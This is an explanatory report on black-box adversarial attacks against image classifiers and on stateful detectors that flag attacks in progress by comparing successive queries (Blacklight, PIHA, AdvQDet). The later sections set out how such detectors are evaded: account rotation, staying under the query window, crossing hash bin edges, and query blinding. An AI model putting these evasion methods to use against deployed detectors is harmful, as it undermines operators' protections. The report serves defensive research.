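# Detecting black-box adversarial attacks in progress from the similarity of successive query updates

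## How does an attacker build an adversarial example from a model's answers alone?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard cases are images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that recognises a tiger cat perfectly but reports a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute such a change directly. Most commercial models only let users submit inputs and receive answers, so an attacker has to find the change by trial and error. In this process, called a query-based black-box attack, the attacker sends an input, reads the answer, alters the input and sends it again, often thousands of times. The operator receives every input, nearly all of them before the adversarial example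 is finished, and so has a chance to notice the attack while it is under way.

### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a research collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072. Researchers often scale pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes d 150,528. The classifier computes a probability for every class from x, and its label f(x) is the class with the highest probability.

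*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial example for an image x with true label y as any x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. The perturbation budget r is the largest change allowed from the original image. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one and generally needs more queries.

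The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change v. Two norms dominate this literature:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes in opposite order. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Shifting only one value, by 0.5, gives a size of 0.5 in both norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows only the second.

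A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the perturbation budget. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025), which introduced the detector GWAD, sets the budget at a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.8, which is large compared with the perturbations that the better attacks achieve.

### What the attacker can see

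A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Some services return class probabilities (soft-label access), and others return only the predicted class (hard-label access). Many papers call the corresponding attacks "score-based" and "decision-based", respectively.

Hard-label access makes the attack more difficult, but it is also the more realistic assumption. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that medical-imaging systems and commercial interfaces withhold confidence values because of privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices.

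Queries cost money and time, so researchers compete to design attacks that need fewer of them. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated that a million queries to a commercial filter for indecent images would cost about $2,400 at 2018 prices. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reported that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time.

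An attacker can also avoid most of the querying by training a substitute model, building an adversarial example against it, and hoping that the example fools the target too. Ilyas and colleagues note that such examples do not always fool the target, especially when the attacker wants a specific wrong label.

### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

An attacker with the full model would use its gradient, a list of d slopes that show how fast an output changes with each input value. An attacker who sees only the outputs can approximate the gradient by comparing outputs at nearby points, which is called zeroth-order gradient estimation. The obvious method is to nudge each input value up and then down, one value at a time, and record the difference in the output. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 queries for a single gradient on CIFAR-10 and more than 300,000 on ImageNet.

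Ilyas and colleagues replaced the single values with random directions that change every pixel at once. Their attack is called NES, after natural evolution strategies, the family of optimisation methods its estimator comes from. Below, p(x) is the class probability that the attacker wants to lower or raise. One estimate works as follows.

1. Draw a vector u of d random values from a normal distribution.
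2. Query the model at x + εu and at x − εu, where ε is a small number.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first and divide by 2ε. The result approximates the slope of p along u.
4. Multiply u by that slope, so that directions in which p changes steeply count for more.
5. Repeat with n random vectors and average the results.

As a formula:

ĝ = (1 / 2εn) · Σⱼ [ p(x + εuⱼ) − p(x − εuⱼ) ] · uⱼ

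Suppose a picture x has only two values, (0.5, 0.5), and the model gives its true class a probability of 0.60. The real gradient, which the attacker does not know, is (0.4, −0.2). Let ε = 0.1.

For u₁ = (1, 1), the queries (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) return 0.62 and 0.58. The slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, and multiplying it by u₁ gives (0.2, 0.2). For u₂ = (1, −1), the queries (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) return 0.66 and 0.54. The slope is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, and multiplying it by u₂ gives (0.6, −0.6). Averaging the two vectors gives the true gradient, (0.4, −0.2), using four queries.

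Ilyas and colleagues then move every input value by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the estimate, and clip any value that falls outside the budget. In the example, a step of 0.05 moves the input to (0.45, 0.55) and lowers the probability of the true class to 0.57. The attacker then makes a new estimate from that point.

The estimate in the toy case is exact because the function is linear and two perpendicular directions cover both dimensions. Real attacks use far fewer directions than there are dimensions. With 50 random directions on CIFAR-10, each step takes 100 queries, and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. This estimate is poor, but an attacker does not need a much better one. According to Liu and colleagues, correct signs for the top 20 to 30% of the gradient's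 components are enough for success rates above 70% on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. The method depends heavily on the classifier's probabilities. When only the top label was available, Ilyas and colleagues computed a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. They succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

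### HopSkipJump: the same idea with labels only

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries that hard-label attacks need by working at the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another. There, some small changes to the input produce the correct label and others a wrong one, and the attacker can use the split to work out which way the boundary faces. Far from the boundary, small changes all produce the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

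Unlike NES, HopSkipJump (HSJA) starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original blended with more and more random noise until the label changes. A binary search between this image and the original finds a first point on the decision boundary. The attack then repeats three steps, and each round brings the image closer to the original.

1. Estimate a direction. The attacker draws B random vectors of length 1 and queries the model at xₜ + δu for each, where xₜ is the current boundary point and δ is a small number. Vectors that lead to a wrong label count as +1 and the others as −1. The weighted average, (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b with φ standing for that +1 or −1, approximates the direction that leads most directly into the adversarial region. Subtracting the mean of φ first reduces the noise when xₜ lies slightly off the boundary.
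2. Take a step in that direction. In round t the first attempt has the length of the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the model gives the correct label at the new point, the attacker halves the step and tries again.
3. Search for the decision boundary. The attacker tests the midpoint between the new point and the original, keeps the half of the line that contains the change of label, and goes on halving until the remaining interval is tiny.

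Like NES, this is zeroth-order estimation, but it uses a yes or no instead of a probability. Chen and colleagues prove that, as δ shrinks, the direction of the expected estimate at the boundary approaches that of the true gradient. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, the median ℓ2 distance to the original was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Targeted attacks were slower, with a median of 2.53 after 1,000 queries.

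### Other rules for choosing the next query

Boundary Attack, the work of Brendel and colleagues, is the older hard-label method on which HSJA improved. It also starts from a mislabelled image, but then takes a random walk. The attacker draws a random step that keeps the distance to the original constant, and, if the label stays wrong, adds a small move towards the original. Steps that restore the correct label go to waste. That is costly: in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Boundary Attack stood at a median distance of 2.34 after 5,000 queries, against HSJA's 0.21. (Park and colleagues list it among the soft-label attacks, although it needs only the label.)

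*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) treats the hard-label problem as a search for the direction in which the boundary lies closest to the original. Measuring the distance to the boundary along one direction takes a binary search, but comparing a slightly rotated direction with the current one takes a single query. The attacker moves the same distance along the new direction and checks the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. The attacker combines many of these comparisons into a gradient estimate, uses it to adjust the direction, and measures the distance again.

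*Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes Sign-Flip, an attack that works with hard labels and the ℓ∞ norm. In each round, the attacker adds random noise to the current perturbation, fits the result within a slightly smaller ℓ∞ budget, and queries the model. The attacker then reverses the perturbation's sign at a few random positions, initially about 0.1% of the total, and queries again. The attacker keeps each change only if the label is still wrong.

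*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, an attack that needs little more than the model's output probabilities. The attacker fixes a set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as individual pixel values or wave patterns, then picks one at random and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, the attacker keeps the change; if not, the attacker tries subtracting it instead. On average this takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. The method works because, for most directions, either adding or subtracting lowers the true class's probability. In the paper's test, this was true of 73% of pixel directions and 98% of low-frequency wave patterns. On ImageNet, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with wave patterns.

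*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) likewise reads probabilities and estimates no gradient, using random search instead. It chooses a square patch at a random position and shifts each colour channel within it up or down to the limit of the ℓ∞ budget. The attacker keeps the patch only if it reduces the classifier's margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best previous ℓ∞ attack, which suggests that an attacker loses little by not estimating gradients.

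### Where the queries go

The supplement to *Mind the Gap* breaks down the queries that six attacks make against a MobileNet-V2 model trained on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 5,000 queries. The six do not include Square Attack.

| Attack | Answers needed | Estimates a gradient | Zeroth-order optimisation | Line or binary search | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Soft label | Yes | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
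| SimBA | Soft label | No | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| HSJA | Hard label | Yes | 96.06% | 3.93% | 0.01% |
| Sign-OPT | Hard label | Yes | 71.67% | 28.14% | 0.19% |
| Sign-Flip | Hard label | No | 99.80% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| Boundary Attack | Hard label | No | 90.42% | 0.50% | 9.08% |

The figure for HSJA follows from its design. With the stopping rule that Park and colleagues used, a binary search on CIFAR-10 takes 13 queries. Estimating the direction takes 100√t queries in round t. A budget of 5,000 queries covers about 16 rounds, so the binary searches use about 200 queries, or 4%. Sign-OPT uses many more queries for searching because it remeasures the distance to the boundary after every change of direction and also searches for a good step size.

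Three of the six attacks do not estimate gradients, although Park and colleagues describe the column for zeroth-order optimisation as gradient estimation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues state that Sign-Flip does not need to estimate gradients. The survey *BlackboxBench* (2023) classes both SimBA and Square Attack as random search, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also describes SimBA as free of gradient estimation. For these attacks, a high percentage in the column means that nearly every query tested a candidate change to the image.

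Detectors that rely on a regularity in how attackers sample around a point to estimate a gradient may miss attackers who search at random, because the regularity may not appear in their queries. Random search is not rare. Liu and colleagues describe a line of recent hard-label attacks, including RayS and ADBA, that search directly among patterns of plus and minus signs instead of explicitly estimating a gradient.

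### Two traces in the stream of queries

All of these attacks send similar queries, because the attacker either samples around one point or moves away from it in small steps, leaving most of the picture unchanged. For example, Chen and colleagues set HSJA's probe size δ to roughly the current distance from the original divided by d. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.56, that gives a probe with an ℓ2 length of about 0.0002, equivalent to changing a single pixel by a twentieth of one brightness level. They also noted that a service might treat a large number of similar queries in a short time as fraud. Stateful detectors apply this idea by storing past queries and comparing each new one with them.

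The changes from each query to the next, called updates, form a second trace. In the two-value example above, the attacker queried (0.6, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), in that order. The first and third updates passed straight through the starting point. The same updates would occur around any other image, because subtracting one query from the next cancels out the image. GWAD looks for such regularities using delta similarity, the cosine of the angle between two successive updates.

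Both traces come from the construction of an adversarial example, so looking for them differs from recognising a finished one. Most defences are what Park and colleagues call "post-mortem", meaning that they assume the adversarial example already exists and try to resist or detect it. A detector of attacks in progress examines a sequence of queries, none of which need be a valid adversarial example. In a soft-label attack, the model labels almost every query correctly until the last. In a hard-label attack, the model mislabels many queries from the start, but those queries exceed the perturbation budget. Detecting the sequence early can stop the attacker from finishing the adversarial example, but it gives no protection against one that the attacker built on a substitute model and submits once.

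## How do detectors that compare the queries themselves work?

Input-space monitoring looks for queries that resemble earlier ones. It works only if harmless queries are much less alike than an attacker's. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured this difference for eight attacks on ImageNet and found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer in ℓ2 distance than two randomly chosen harmless images.

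### The parts of a stateful detector

Feng and colleagues describe a stateful detector as a set of parts that sit in front of the classifier.

1. The feature extractor turns each query x into a compact description h(x), for example a list of a few hundred numbers or a set of hash codes.
2. The query store holds the descriptions of past queries, up to a fixed capacity.
3. The similarity procedure measures how far h(x) lies from the closest entries in the store.
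4. The action function compares that distance with a threshold. A distance below the threshold counts as a collision, and the service then refuses to answer, bans the account or takes some other step. Without a collision, the classifier answers as usual.

The new description also goes into the store, so that later queries can collide with it.

Comparing raw pixels would be simplest, but an attacker can easily inflate the pixel distances between queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that slightly brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by adding 0.05 to every value moves it by 2.77 in ℓ2 distance. That is 13 times the median distance from the original that HopSkipJump reaches after 5,000 queries. An attacker could therefore keep the queries far apart in pixel distance by brightening or darkening each one by a random amount. Storing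 every picture in full would also take up space and put users' privacy at risk.

### The 2019 detector: a learned encoder and account bans

Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a neural network to supply a better description. Their encoder E turns a CIFAR-10 picture into 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike should land close together. They started from a small CIFAR-10 classifier, replaced its last layer, and trained the result on pairs of pictures. In some pairs, one picture a came with an altered copy a′, which they had rotated, shifted, brightened or changed in a similar way. Other pairs held two different pictures, b and c. Training minimised this loss:

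L = ‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²)

The first term shrinks as the altered copy moves towards its original. The second term shrinks as the two different pictures move apart, and it reaches zero once they are at least m = √10 apart.

The detector keeps a separate store of past queries for each account. For every new query, it finds the k nearest stored queries in the encoded space, averages the k distances, and flags the query if the average falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 50 of 50,000 harmless images, if the whole set arrived as queries in random order. They conceded that a real service might need a lower rate of false alarms.

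Averaging over more neighbours (a larger k) allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart. However, the detector cannot flag anything until an account has sent k queries. The gain from increasing k levelled off at around 50, so that value was chosen.

After a detection, the service can ban the account, and the attacker then has to open a new one, which starts with an empty store. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore let each attack run to the end and counted the detections, since each one would get an account banned. The attacks were targeted and used only labels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

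| Attack | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

The detector flagged both attacks about once every 51 queries. This is the fastest rate possible, because 50 queries have to fill the store before the next one can trigger a detection. The difference between 6,377 and 288 detections therefore reflects only the length of the attacks.

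Having 288 accounts banned for one adversarial example is a serious obstacle if each account requires a new credit card or telephone number, but not if accounts are cheap, because the attacker receives 50 answers from each account before the ban. In an earlier version of their paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five attacks against the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. The detector raised its first alarm after 52 to 54 queries and had a hit rate of only 1.0 to 1.8%. Attackers who continued from another account succeeded 78 to 100% of the time. An attacker could also avoid detection by stopping at 50 queries per account.

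The protection is also limited to adversarial examples close to a particular picture, as it is for every detector in this section. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2019 experiments was right 92% of the time, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after submitting about 13 ordinary pictures.

### Blacklight: hashes in a shared store

Blacklight, a detector by Li and colleagues, does not depend on accounts. It keeps one store of queries for all users and rejects every query that closely matches an earlier one, whoever sent it. Opening new accounts therefore doesn't help an attacker, and a harmless user who triggers a false alarm has one query refused instead of losing their account. The shared store has to hold far more queries than a store for one account, so the comparison must be fast. Blacklight uses the following steps to reduce each picture to a fingerprint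 of 50 hash codes, which a computer can look up in a table.

1. Quantise the pixels. Blacklight divides each pixel value, from 0 to 255, by 50 and drops the remainder. A change of a few brightness levels usually leaves the resulting number the same.
2. Cut the picture into segments. It lays the rows of pixels end to end and slides a window of 20 values along them, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 overlapping segments. For ImageNet the window is 50 values wide.
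3. Hash each segment with a one-way function such as SHA-3. Identical segments get the same code, while segments that differ in a single value get unrelated codes.
4. Keep the 50 highest codes. Since the codes are effectively random numbers, this amounts to drawing a random sample of segments, but the same picture always produces the same sample.
5. Compare the fingerprint with the stored ones. If any stored fingerprint shares more than 25 codes with it, the query collides.

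This example uses a row of eight pixels so that one comparison can be followed by hand. The window is three pixels wide, each fingerprint holds four codes, and more than two matches count as a collision. The first query has the values 212, 118, 23, 64, 180, 131, 77 and 202. Dividing each by 50 and dropping the remainder gives 4, 2, 0, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 4.

The attacker then changes every pixel by two or three levels and sends 214, 116, 25, 62, 183, 129, 79 and 199. These values become 4, 2, 0, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3. Only the last number differs, because 202 and 199 lie on either side of 200. Each row yields six segments. The codes below are invented two-digit numbers, whereas real ones are 256 bits long.

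| Segment | First query | Code | Second query | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 2 0 | 17 | 4 2 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 0 1 | 88 | 2 0 1 | 88 |
| 3 | 0 1 3 | 52 | 0 1 3 | 52 |
| 4 | 1 3 2 | 93 | 1 3 2 | 93 |
| 5 | 3 2 1 | 35 | 3 2 1 | 35 |
| 6 | 2 1 4 | 71 | 2 1 3 | 64 |

The four highest codes are 93, 88, 71 and 52 for the first query and 93, 88, 64 and 52 for the second. Three codes match, so Blacklight rejects the second query. An unrelated row such as 30, 45, 160, 170, 90, 20, 210 and 140 becomes 0, 0, 3, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2. It shares no segment with the first query, so it passes.

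An attacker who knew that a bin ends at 200 could push pixels across that edge on purpose, changing many codes at little cost. Blacklight therefore adds a secret random number s, called a salt, to each pixel value before quantising it:

Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋

If s is 30 for the last pixel, its values of 202 and 199 become 232 and 229, which fall into the same bin. The attacker cannot tell where the bin edges lie.

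How different must two pictures be for Blacklight to miss the resemblance? The 2020 version of the paper gives a bound. Suppose each picture has N codes, of which D differ, and each fingerprint keeps S of them. The probability that more than T codes match is at most

Q⁺(D) = Σₖ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), for k from T + 1 to S,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance of drawing more than T shared codes when picking S at random. With Blacklight's settings for CIFAR-10, the bound is 99.8% when 30% of the codes differ, 44% when half of them do, and 0.1% when 70% do. The detection rates that Li and colleagues measured followed the bound closely, so Blacklight effectively stops recognising a picture once about half of its segments have changed.

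A little noise can change half of the segments, since a segment keeps its code only if none of its values crosses a bin edge. If pixel values lie evenly within the bins, noise that moves each value by an average of a levels pushes about a/50 of them across an edge. Half of the 20-value segments change when a is about 1.7 levels out of 255. For the 50-value segments used with ImageNet, 0.7 levels are enough. Standard attacks probe with much smaller changes. In the 2019 experiments, for example, NES used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, or a quarter of a level.

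Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image datasets (handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). It detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. HopSkipJump, for example, had always succeeded on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, after 1,205 queries on average. Blacklight first flagged it after about seven queries and had a hit rate of 97.1%. Boundary Attack was the hardest to detect. Detection took between 18 and 42 queries on average, and the hit rate was about 64% on every dataset except ImageNet. An attack's failure is weak evidence for Blacklight if the attack rarely worked without it. The label-only version of NES, for example, fooled the undefended digit classifier only 1% of the time.

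Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the four test sets, but it rose when harmless pictures resembled one another. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures. It also flagged an average of 0.37% across 20 sets of 80,000 Flickr photographs, each found with a single search word, with a maximum of 1.01% for "snail". For frames from YouTube videos, the rate was 1.74%, or roughly 9,600 refused queries out of 554,000.

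Li and colleagues had removed exact duplicates first, including 33,227 video frames. An exact copy always matches its original under the matching rule, so a service whose users resubmit the same files would see more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises the same concern about stills from security cameras, which both Blacklight and the 2019 detector may flag.

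### PIHA: a perceptual hash

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a shared store and rejects colliding queries, as Blacklight does, but describes each picture with a perceptual hash, a code that should change little as long as the picture looks much the same. Li and colleagues had considered perceptual hashes and decided against them. In their tests, dhash, a common perceptual hash, flagged more than 10% of the harmless Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

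PIHA uses its own hash, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes. PIHA first blurs the picture slightly, then keeps each pixel's hue but discards its saturation and brightness, and finally adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. Independent noise largely cancels out in these sums, because averaging over 49 pixels reduces it to a seventh of its size.

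The last step, the local binary pattern, compares each block with the eight around it and writes a 1 for each neighbour whose total is at least as high and a 0 for the others. If a block has a total of 310 and its neighbours have 300, 320, 305, 290, 340, 310, 280 and 315, the pattern is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Adding the same amount to all nine totals does not change the pattern. PIHA then finds the stored hash that differs from the new one in the fewest positions.

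Feng and colleagues write that PIHA and Blacklight were both remarkably successful against the standard attacks of the time. AdvQDet's developers made a broader comparison a year later, in which PIHA did less well.

### AdvQDet: an encoder trained on adversarial pictures

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, returned to a learned encoder, but a much larger one. They started with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. This encoder turns an image into 512 numbers. They adapted it by training 20 extra inputs, called prompt tokens, that the encoder processes together with the image.

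The training uses two altered versions of each ImageNet picture, made for example by cropping or recolouring it. Wang and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on both versions to obtain a pair of adversarial pictures. For each pair (i, j), training minimises

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity between two encodings, k runs over the pictures in the current batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar pictures from dissimilar ones. The loss falls when the encodings of a pair move closer together relative to the rest of the batch. The clean and the adversarial pairs count equally. The 2019 encoder had seen only ordinary alterations such as rotation and noise, so the adversarial pairs are the main addition.

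AdvQDet counts a query as a collision if the cosine similarity between its encoding and any stored encoding exceeds 0.95 for small pictures or 0.9 for larger ones. It can then return the answer it gave to the earlier, similar query, so the attacker learns nothing new. A harmless user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer, which is usually right if the two pictures really are alike.

Wang and colleagues tested AdvQDet, Blacklight and PIHA against seven attacks on five image collections. AdvQDet detected 97% of the attacks within three queries and 99% within five, and no attack succeeded against it. The table shows the results for ImageNet. Three of the attacks are new to this report: QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random vectors from a smaller space; SurFree, a hard-label attack that searches random directions without estimating a gradient; and ZOO, a soft-label attack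 that estimates the gradient from small differences in the output.

| Attack | Blacklight: success rate | Blacklight: queries to detection | PIHA: success rate | PIHA: queries to detection | AdvQDet: success rate | AdvQDet: queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4% | 238.2 | 8% | 228.9 | 0% | 3.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 8.5 | 0% | 9.6 | 0% | 3.9 |
| NES | 0% | 3.1 | 10% | 266.9 | 0% | 2.5 |
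| QEBA | 0% | 8.5 | 0% | 9.6 | 0% | 3.9 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 2.0 | 30% | 9.1 | 0% | 2.0 |
| SurFree | 0% | 9.0 | 0% | 9.7 | 0% | 2.0 |
| ZOO | 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 4.3 | 0% | 2.0 |

Over all five collections, Blacklight detected only 50% of the attacks within five queries and PIHA only 39%. These figures understate how well both worked. Blacklight usually needed seven to eleven queries to detect HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree, so it caught almost none of them within five, but none of those attacks succeeded against it. Speed matters more against Square Attack, which needed an average of only 17 queries to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. With PIHA defending that classifier, Square Attack still succeeded in 28% of cases.

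The comparison measured attack success, the share of attacks detected within three or five queries, and the average number of queries to detection, but not false positives. An encoder that places all variants of a picture close together may also place two harmless photographs of one scene close together. Unless the detectors are compared at the same false positive rate, it is hard to say how much of AdvQDet's lead comes from a better encoder and how much from a threshold that flags queries more readily.

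### The trade-off between detection and false positives

For a given feature extractor, loosening the threshold can only add to the queries that a detector flags, both attack queries and harmless ones. Hooda and colleagues tried to establish what determines the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging harmless queries, first for a simplified detector and then for feature extractors in general.

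The simplified detector rounds every input value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result is identical to a stored one. Each harmless picture comes from its own normal distribution around a point with whole-number coordinates. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each of the d values. With α_det for the share of attack queries detected, α_fp for the false positive rate and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the published bound is

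α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d · (1 − α_fp)

The last step of the proof contains a slip. The term raised to the power d is the probability that the noise moves every value by more than half a unit, but moving one value that far is enough to change the rounded picture. The inequality still holds, but for thousands of values its right-hand side is practically 1, so it excludes nothing.

Replacing the term with the correct probability, 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d, makes the bound very strict. For a picture with 3,072 values and noise of 0.2 units, the detector could flag attack queries only slightly more often than harmless ones. Most real detectors are less fragile because they do not require an exact match. Blacklight, for example, tolerates differences in almost half of the codes.

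The general theorem covers any feature extractor H and any threshold τ, provided that distances between features keep roughly in step with distances between pictures. For every pair of pictures there must be constants K_L and K_U such that

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The attacker again adds normal noise δ with standard deviation β. The proof has three steps.

1. If the detector flags x + δ as a match for x, their features are at most τ apart. The noise can then be no longer than τ/K_L, so α_det is at most the probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.
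2. Any two harmless pictures less than τ/K_U apart will collide. Let M be the average distance between harmless pictures. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives α_fp ≥ 1 − M·K_U/τ. A detector with false positive rate α_fp must therefore have a threshold no higher than K_U·M/(1 − α_fp).
3. Inserting the highest permitted threshold into the first result gives

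α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp) )

Hooda and colleagues express this probability using gamma functions, which describe the length of a normally distributed random vector. A lower false positive rate, stronger noise, and harmless pictures that resemble one another more closely each reduce the upper bound on the detection rate.

The ceiling is too high to constrain a detector against ordinary attacks. In high dimensions, the length of the noise is almost always close to β√d, so the ceiling has an effect only if β√d exceeds roughly (K_U/K_L)·M/(1 − α_fp). If two harmless CIFAR-10 pictures are 18 apart on average, the feature extractor preserves distances perfectly, and the false positive rate is close to zero, β would have to exceed 0.32, about a third of the full brightness range. Attackers use less noise than this, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that catches every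 query and raises almost no false alarms.

The assumption about distances is also hard to meet. Blacklight and PIHA give some different pictures identical features, so K_L is zero and there is no bound. Any continuous encoder that compresses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred numbers has the same problem, because it must map some distinct inputs to the same output. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that the two hashes are not continuous and estimate the constants from sample pictures instead. They found a wider range of ratios for PIHA, took this as a sign that it could detect more, and measured higher detection rates for it than for Blacklight. A higher upper bound does not by itself raise the detection rate, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem, but they were made with simple noise instead of complete attacks. Against complete attacks, Wang and colleagues found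 PIHA weaker than Blacklight.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues estimated false positives from samples of up to a million images and detection from 100 images with added noise. At every noise level, detecting more attack queries meant accepting more false positives. Stronger noise made the trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors performed poorly once β exceeded 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. A better feature extractor can improve the trade-off, which moving the threshold cannot do.

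Spreading out their queries has a drawback for attackers too. When Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients with stronger noise, the estimates were less accurate, and following them increased the classifier's error by less. An attacker therefore wants queries just far enough apart to avoid collisions. The adaptive attack OARS uses the detector's refusals to find this spacing.

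## How did attackers get past detectors of similar queries?

The first attempts to evade input-space monitoring disguised the attack's queries without changing the attack itself. They mostly failed because the disguise also corrupted the information in the model's answers. OARS, published in 2023, instead enlarges the attack's steps until the detector stops rejecting them. By 2026, attackers had also found ways around the hash that Blacklight uses to compare images.

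### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner devised query blinding in 2019 to test their own detector. The attacker wants the classifier's output f(x) for a picture x but never submits x. A blinding function turns x into one or more altered pictures, and a revealing function estimates f(x) from the classifier's outputs for them. In most of the experiments, the blinding function made one random alteration, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and the revealing function used the output for the altered picture as its estimate of f(x).

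To get past the detector, an attacker has to alter each query enough to move it far from earlier ones without changing the model's answer. Brightening a picture of a cat, for example, usually leaves the label unchanged. But the attacker learns from small differences between the answers to neighbouring queries, and random alterations add unrelated differences.

In the earlier two-value example of gradient estimation, the attacker queried (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), received 0.62 and 0.58, and correctly inferred a slope of 0.2. If blinding shifts the first query by (0.1, −0.1) and the second by (−0.1, 0.1), the model receives (0.7, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5) and returns 0.68 and 0.52. An attacker who treats these as the answers to the original queries computes a slope of 0.8, four times too high. Averaging over more queries reduces the error but creates more chances of a collision.

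Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined several alterations with the label-only version of NES. They also trained an auto-encoder, a neural network that redraws a picture, to produce versions that are far apart in pixel distance but keep their label. The last column below shows the average number of queries per detection.

| Alteration | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
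|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| Scaling of pixel values | 27% | 12,600 | 246 | 51 |
| Shifting the picture | 4% | 6,710 | 131 | 51 |
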